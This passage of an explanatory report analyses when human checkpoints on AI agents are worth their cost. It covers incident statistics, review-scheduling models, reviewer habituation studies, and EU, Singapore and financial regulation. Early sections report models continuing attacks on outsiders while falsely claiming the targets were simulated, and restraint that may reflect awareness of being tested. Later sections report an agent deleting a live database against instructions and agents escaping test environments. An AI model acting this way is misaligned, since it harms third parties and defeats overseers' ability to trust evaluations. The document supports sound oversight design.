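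A monitor that accepts the agent's stated reasons could miss some of these attacks. Mythos 5 often justified continuing by claiming that the people involved were simulated, citing evidence that didn't support this. For example, the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, and the model took this to mean that the maintainer was an AI agent, though many human programmers keep such files. In a large share of the attacking runs, the models did not consider harm at all.

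Six of the seven models frequently continued the attack in situations where, when asked directly, they said it would do harm. The six included OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure was not specific to one developer. But every model started from a summary of work in which Mythos 5 had already prepared the attack. In the experiments on planted errors, a bad history could lead a model to repeat the mistake, and an inherited plan may have raised the attack rates in the same way. The inherited plan can't be the whole explanation, though, because Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios, and other models attacked outsiders in a range of those too.

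Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model, was the exception and did not attack in the replays. It also showed more awareness that it might be under test, and models with that awareness generally held back, so its restraint may not reflect better judgment. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognized the simulation too often. As models get better at recognizing simulations, replays become less reliable evidence of what they would do in a real task.

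The replays also don't test the effect of length. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, which would explain why its answers were better than its actions. If so, difficulty would raise the risk of both this kind of failure and ordinary mistakes. Testing this would require putting the same temptation in an easy task and a hard one, but the replays kept the task fixed.

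### What an incident count can and cannot establish

Incident reports list failures but rarely the number of successful runs, which is needed to calculate failure rates. Suppose a company ran 10,000 short tasks and 500 long ones, and recorded 20 incidents on the short tasks and 10 on the long ones. The long tasks had the higher incident rate, 2% compared with 0.2%, despite having fewer incidents. Similarly, a widely used model will produce more incidents than an equally reliable model that few people use.

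California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which it says agents escaped their testing environments. Without the number of runs, nobody can turn that count into a rate or compare it fairly with another developer's. The count also depends on how thoroughly people searched. Anthropic's first search, for example, missed one of its four incidents.

Publicity distorts the sample further. Few people would have heard about a $31 grocery order if the customer had not been a newspaper columnist. Many similar mistakes probably end in a refund and leave no public record, while a deleted database or an attack on a stranger attracts attention. Published incidents therefore make agents' failures look more severe than they usually are, and they are of little use for estimating how often small failures happen.

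A single incident also can't distinguish a consistent fault from bad luck. Agent A from the first section, whose failures always repeat, and Agent B, whose failures are random, each have a 10% chance of failing a randomly chosen task, so one failure is no evidence about which of the two an operator has. If the agent fails again when the task is rerun, the odds in favour of a consistent fault rise tenfold, because a second failure was certain for A but had only a 10% chance for B. Most incident reports don't include a rerun, often for good reason, since it could damage another production database. AISI's simulated tools allow reruns without that risk, but they only help if the model doesn't detect the simulation.

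The incidents provide almost no evidence about model scale, because the agents in these five cases ran on closed models whose developers have not published the parameter counts. Comparing Mythos 5 with the other models in AISI's test shows that the model mattered, but can't show whether size was a factor.

The cases are better evidence that an easy task can lead to a more severe failure than a hard one. In October 2026, OpenAI released research mathematics from an internal model, a very difficult task. The next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts, The Rundown AI reports, because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. The withdrawal was embarrassing but did little damage. Lemkin's instruction to change nothing was far simpler, yet the agent ignored it and wiped out a live database. A rule that sent only long or difficult tasks to a reviewer would have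 covered the mathematics but missed the deletion. The warning sign was the agent's permission to write to the live data, which anyone could have checked before the run began.

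## When a human checkpoint is worth its cost

A person who approved every action would probably have stopped Replit's agent from deleting Lemkin's database, but would have had time for little else. A human checkpoint is a point at which the agent stops until a person has reviewed its work or approved its next action. It pays for itself when

P(failure) × harm × P(reviewer catches it in time) > cost of the review

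Harm here means the loss that catching a failure would prevent. The cost covers the reviewer's time, the delay, and any good work the reviewer wrongly rejects.

A review is worth its cost when the agent's failure rate is above a threshold, which is the cost of the review divided by the harm from a failure and by the chance that the reviewer catches it. The table uses assumed values of $30 for the cost and 80% for the chance of a catch. The last column gives the number of consecutive runs without a failure that an operator would need to be 95% confident that the agent's failure rate is below the threshold.

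| Job | Harm | Review pays if the failure rate is above | Clean runs needed to drop the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft of an internal report | $200 | 19% | 15 |
| Price quote sent to a customer | $2,000 | 1.9% | 159 |
| Command that could wipe a live database | $1 million | 0.004% | about 80,000 |

Measuring task difficulty helps an operator tell which of an agent's jobs are more likely to fail, while switching models can change the failure rate on all of them. If a better model cut failures on price quotes from 5% to 0.5%, the operator could stop reviewing the quotes.

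The harm a failure causes, and whether anyone can undo it, depend mainly on what the agent has permission to do, not on the task's difficulty or the choice of model. For the database command, hardly any operator could run enough tests to justify dropping the review, no matter how easy the task is or how good the model is.

Difficulty also affects the chance that a reviewer catches an error, because eight hours of work takes longer to check than ten minutes of it. A quick review may therefore be least effective on the jobs that fail most often. How late a review can happen depends on whether the agent's work can be undone. A reviewer can still correct an internal report the next morning, but reading the log of a deletion won't restore the data.

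### How often to check a long task

Under Ord's constant-hazard model, an agent with a half-life of eight hours succeeds half the time on a task that would take a person eight hours. If a person reviews only the finished work and every failure sends the agent back to the start, the agent needs two attempts on average, or 16 hours of work.

Now suppose a person checks every two hours, so that after a failure the agent repeats only the last two hours of work. The agent completes each two-hour segment with probability 2^(−1/4), or 84%. The expected total is 8/0.84, or about 9.5 hours.

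The checks take time too. Reviewing only at the end requires two reviews on average, while checking every two hours requires 4.76. If each review takes c hours, the frequent checks win when

9.5 + 4.76c < 16 + 2c

which holds if c is less than about 2.35 hours. The next table compares more schedules, adding the hours of work and review together.

| Schedule | Expected work | Total with 15-minute reviews | Total with 1-hour reviews | Total with 3-hour reviews |
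|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the end only | 16.0 | 16.5 | 18.0 | 22.0 |
| Every four hours | 11.3 | 12.0 | 14.1 | 19.8 |
| Every two hours | 9.5 | 10.7 | 14.3 | 23.8 |
| Every hour | 8.7 | 10.9 | 17.4 | 34.9 |

One check halfway through provides most of the benefit, and hourly checks are rarely worth the trouble.

These totals count an hour of agent work as equal to an hour of a reviewer's time. But the model measures work by how long a person would need, and an agent may do it much faster and more cheaply. If an hour of agent work costs a tenth as much as an hour of the reviewer's time, the limit for two-hourly checks falls from 2.35 hours to 14 minutes. However, two hours of work should take less time to review than eight. If review time is proportional to the amount of work, the frequent checks also save reviewing time and are always the better choice.

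Frequent checks are less useful with a better model and more useful on a longer task. If the half-life were 32 hours, checking every two hours would reduce the expected work only from 9.5 hours to 8.4, and would be worthwhile only if each check took less than 23 minutes. With the original agent, a 32-hour task would require an expected 512 hours of work if a person reviewed it only at the end, but 38 hours if a person checked it every two hours.

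#### What happens when the assumptions fail

The hazard may not be constant, but its shape hardly changes the total if the agent still succeeds half the time overall and a retry faces the same hazard as the first attempt did at that point. With a Weibull shape of 0.6 (a falling hazard) or 2 (a rising one), checks every two hours still give a total between 9.5 and 9.6 hours. The shape does affect where the checks should go. With the falling hazard, the agent fails 26% of the time in its first two hours, and 10% of the time in the last two if it gets that far. With the rising hazard, those figures are 4% and 26%. If a fresh start resets a rising hazard, as it seemed to do when Zhao split the arithmetic puzzles, the total falls to about 8.4 hours.

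Reviewers also miss some errors. If they catch 80% of failed segments and nobody notices the rest later, about 14% of the jobs they accept will contain an error. With a single final review and the same catch rate, 17% would. More checks therefore save a lot of work but make the accepted results only slightly more reliable.

The most doubtful assumption is that retries are independent, since METR's agents usually got the same result every time they repeated a task. If an agent fails the same half of its eight-hour tasks every time, retrying them will never work. A check at two hours can still stop a failing attempt early, but after one or two failures somebody needs to change the instructions, the tools or the model.

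The example also requires work that a person can check after two hours. A half-finished database migration may give a reviewer very little to evaluate.

### An experiment on when to check

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a more detailed version of this calculation. They first watched eight people supervise real agents. When a result was wrong, people typically went back to the beginning, looked for the first bad step, explained the correction, and waited while the agent redid everything from there. If i is the last step known to be correct and j is the next check, the expected time to finish is

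T(i, j) = confirm + P(all correct up to j) · V(j) + Σₘ P(first error at m) · [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)]

V is the expected remaining time when all later checks are in the best places. A program works backward from the last step to find the schedule with the shortest total time. Each step can have its own accuracy, and the program schedules fewer checks as accuracy rises.

The researchers then had 48 people supervise simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps. The schedule of checks was based on an assumed step accuracy between 87.5% and 93%, at which an agent would finish about a third of tasks without an error. Scheduled checks cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%, compared with a single check at the end. They cut time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but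 increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. About 81% of participants preferred the scheduled checks.

The saving is much smaller than in the eight-hour example, partly because the agent restarted from the first error rather than the beginning. It would probably be even smaller with an agent that made fewer errors, since six of each participant's seven trials contained one.

Participants' sense of difficulty was a poor guide to where checks were needed. Many thought the shopping task was trivial and expected few checks, but agents often failed at it. Operators should therefore schedule checks based on observed failure rates where possible.

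Besides saving time, an early check can improve later work that nobody reviews. In the formal model of *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026), a person can review only some stages of a job, but the agent remembers the feedback and uses it in later stages.

### Matching the remedy to the error

For random errors, a retry usually costs less than human review if a good result can be identified with a test. When the output is an answer rather than an action, a vote among several runs can replace the test.

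*Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) followed agents through a series of tasks. When two agents with the same underlying model attempted the same task, one was right and the other wrong in 19% of pairs. Agents gave a wrong or missing answer about 30% of the time, so a second agent would have succeeded after roughly a third of the first one's failures. Fixing the rest would have required something other than a second agent.

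Agents that had checked their own work more often on earlier tasks were less likely to fail the next one. If the checking caused the lower failure rate, having every agent check as often as the top quarter would have prevented about 7% of wrong or missing answers (interval 0% to 14%). Self-checks are worth adding if they take little time or compute, but they can't replace outside review.

Retries and voting won't correct a consistent error. Correcting one takes a person who knows the right answer, a test for that particular mistake, or a clearer instruction. On DMAIC-Bench, for example, telling the agents they were allowed to stop helped the top-ranked model far more than switching to any other model would have. A different model can still be worth trying when the instructions are clear, since leading agents often fail on different tasks.

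An operator thinking of paying for reviews of a weak model's work should also consider buying a better model. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) compared two ways of preparing briefs from company accounts. Either Anthropic's cheaper Haiku model wrote the draft and an AI reviewer checked it, or the more capable Sonnet model worked alone. No wrong figure got through either process on 20 sets of documents, but drafting and reviewing cost 2.2 times as much and took about three times as long. Because neither process let an error through, the comparison can't show which would be more reliable on harder documents.

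For an irreversible action, whether errors are random or consistent matters less, because approval has to come before the action either way. Reviewing the finished product isn't enough because, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out, the effects of a coding agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. A reviewer could approve a correct bug fix without learning that the agent had deleted files elsewhere.

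### Letting the agent ask for help

Operators could save most of the reviewing time if agents called a person only when they needed one. But this requires an agent's confidence to distinguish its failures from its successes, and it often does so poorly. In the table below, an agent fails 20% of its jobs, and a perfect reviewer checks those where the agent is least confident. I assume that confidence follows a bell curve of the same width for successes and for failures.

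| Discrimination | Failures caught by reviewing a fifth of jobs | Jobs to review to catch 90% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (guessing) | 20% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 39% | 74% |
| 0.9 | 67% | 42% |

If the agent's confidence has a discrimination of 0.7, using it to choose which jobs to review nearly doubles the value of a small number of reviews. But an operator who needs to catch nearly every failure would still have to review three quarters of the jobs, and might as well review them all.

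The confidence ratings that Rabanser and colleagues collected also came after the agent had finished, which is too late if it has already sent a payment. An agent can be confident about the wrong question, so a rule to ask when unsure might not have stopped Mythos 5, which often claimed that its targets were simulated.

Asking for help works better when the problem is an unclear instruction, because the agent may be able to spot an ambiguity without predicting its own success. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow in which the agent looks for ambiguities before it carries out a plan. It asks the user about any unresolved choice with real consequences before doing work that depends on the answer. At the end, it must review its own results if it has carried out a plan, made ten tool calls or worked for five minutes. A program can count calls and minutes, so those triggers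 don't depend on the agent's confidence. Requests for help can supplement fixed checkpoints, but they are a poor substitute for human approval before an irreversible action.

### How well people review agents' work

Operators often know least about the chance that a reviewer will catch a failure. In the small study by Zhou and colleagues, participants failed to identify an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Two involved hotel bookings, where it was debatable whether the agent's choice was wrong. In the other three, participants saw that a cooking game had gone badly but couldn't find the first mistake. The agent had kept working after that mistake, and they had expected it to correct itself.

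These participants knew they were in a study of agents' mistakes. Reviewers who see the same agent's work every day may become less careful. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub. They divided each person's reviews into ten equal stages, from earliest to latest.

| | First stage | Last stage |
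|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Approval of human programmers' changes in the same repositories fell over the period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The agents' changes stayed about the same size.

Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern better than justified trust, because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. I don't think the drop in comments settles it, since the agents received updates during the study and better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. Without a measure of code quality, we can't tell from the results how many bad changes got through. But the results do show that an operator can't assume a reviewer will behave the same way after a hundred reviews as after one.

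Requests to approve single actions seem to wear people out faster. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, which some people do to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt left out information the user needed. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Because the sample consists of problem reports, it doesn't measure how often approval prompts succeed.

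Fatigue can cancel the benefit of frequent checks. In the eight-hour example, suppose checking every two hours lowers the reviewer's catch rate from 80% to 60%. About 25% of accepted jobs would then contain an error, compared with 17% after a single careful review at the end.

The burden of interruptions is less clear. In the experiment with 48 people, 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their flow, and the average check took 38% less time because it covered fewer steps. But the sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and supervising the agent was the participants' only job. Somebody who has to leave other work and remember what the agent was doing will spend more time and effort on each check.

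AI reviewers have a related problem. Across 540 separate sessions, *Counting the Bandages* found that nearly every AI review checked either nothing or everything. The reviewers switched between the two near the point where the costs in their instructions broke even. In all 20 cases where they looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, they corrected the figure, so the misses came from not looking. An operator who uses AI reviewers should confirm that they check something, though the experiment doesn't show that people behave the same way.

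Making a human check easier may help more than adding another one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses research in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. It warns that a workflow can include a reviewer who sees too little, arrives too late, has no practical way to check the work, or lacks the authority to stop it. Any one of these problems can reduce the chance of catching an error to nearly zero, while the organization still pays for the review.

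### Official rules and guidance

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy. Their example is an agent that gets nine tasks in ten right but fails unpredictably on the rest. It can still be useful as an assistant, because a person checks its output before it takes effect, but it may be unacceptable if it works alone. This follows from the cost rule, since removing the reviewer reduces the chance of catching a failure to zero. A reviewer who approves everything by habit also catches nothing, so the requirement should depend on how many failures reviewers catch.

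#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach for high-risk systems, including some used in recruitment and credit scoring. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, human oversight must be commensurate with the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it safely, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

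These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The law's stated reasons are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission explains in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the existing rules for AI systems and general-purpose models cover them, and describes its thinking on agents as preliminary. Draft guidelines on high-risk systems, summarized by the law firm Arthur Cox, would assess complex and agentic systems as a whole. A company presumably couldn't avoid the Act's duties by dividing a high-risk job among several agents.

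#### Singapore

Singapore's guidance is more specific about where checkpoints belong, but it isn't law. The government announced the framework in January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The current version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) dates from May, with an update in June. IMDA, the country's infocomm and media regulator, suggests requiring human approval for:

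- high-stakes actions and decisions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work
- anything the user has chosen to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount.

Neither this list nor Article 14 mentions task length or model size. This omission fits the cost rule for severe harms, but it leaves operators with little guidance on how often to review a long, reversible job.

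IMDA also prefers built-in limits to instructions. An agent with read-only access to a database can't delete it, whatever its instructions say or however it interprets them. If the approval system fails or no supervisor is available, IMDA suggests blocking the action by default.

One of its case studies covers CodeBuddy, a coding agent from Tencent. CodeBuddy can read files without approval. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a shell command can be permanent for a project. These settings reduce user fatigue, but a permanent approval can outlast the circumstances that made it safe. CodeBuddy therefore also checks for suspicious versions of approved commands and asks again when it finds one.

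To detect rubber-stamping, the framework recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate could also mean the agent makes few errors. An operator can tell which is true by adding known errors to a sample of harmless work and counting how many the reviewers catch. The share they catch also provides an estimate for the cost rule.

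#### Financial regulators

Financial regulators are moving toward similar triggers. A global financial watchdog called on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when agents must seek human approval, according to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). In November, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority published its expectations for firms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, the regulator is mainly concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions.

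Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important than keeping a person in the loop. The evidence on habitual approval partly supports their view. But holding someone accountable afterward can't reverse a payment, so accountability works best alongside human approval for the few actions that nobody can undo.

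### Checkpoints for different deployments

The table below applies the cost rule to common deployments. Difficulty is measured by the time a skilled person would need for the task, and consistency by repeated runs on a sample of the operator's own tasks. The recommendations are starting points for an operator to adjust as it learns how often the agent fails and how many of those failures its reviewers catch.

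| Deployment | Task difficulty | Measured consistency | Reversibility | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting documents or drafting internal notes | Minutes | Nearly always succeeds | Easy to undo | No approval; a person checks a random sample |
| Fixing bugs in a separate copy of the code | Minutes to hours | Mixed results on the same task | Easy to undo before release | Automatic tests and retries, then one human review before release |
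| Long research or data analysis | A day or more | Mixed results on the same task | Easy to undo until someone relies on it | A check of the plan and at least one intermediate result, then a final review |
| Work with a known weak spot, such as ignoring a failed data check | Any | Fails the same way every time | Easy to undo | A clearer instruction or a test for that mistake; a person decides at that point if neither works |
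| Customer refunds and messages | Minutes | Nearly always succeeds | Hard to undo, limited harm | A cap on amounts, approval above it, and a random sample below it |
| Deleting live data or making large payments | Minutes | Any | Impossible or very hard to undo | Approval before every such action, enforced through permissions |
| Moving a live system to new software | Days | Mixed results on the same task | Easy to undo on a copy, hard after the switch | Rehearsal on a copy, a check after each stage, and approval before the switch |
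| A kind of work the agent has not done before | Unknown | Not yet measured | Any | Review of every job until there is enough data, with irreversible actions blocked |
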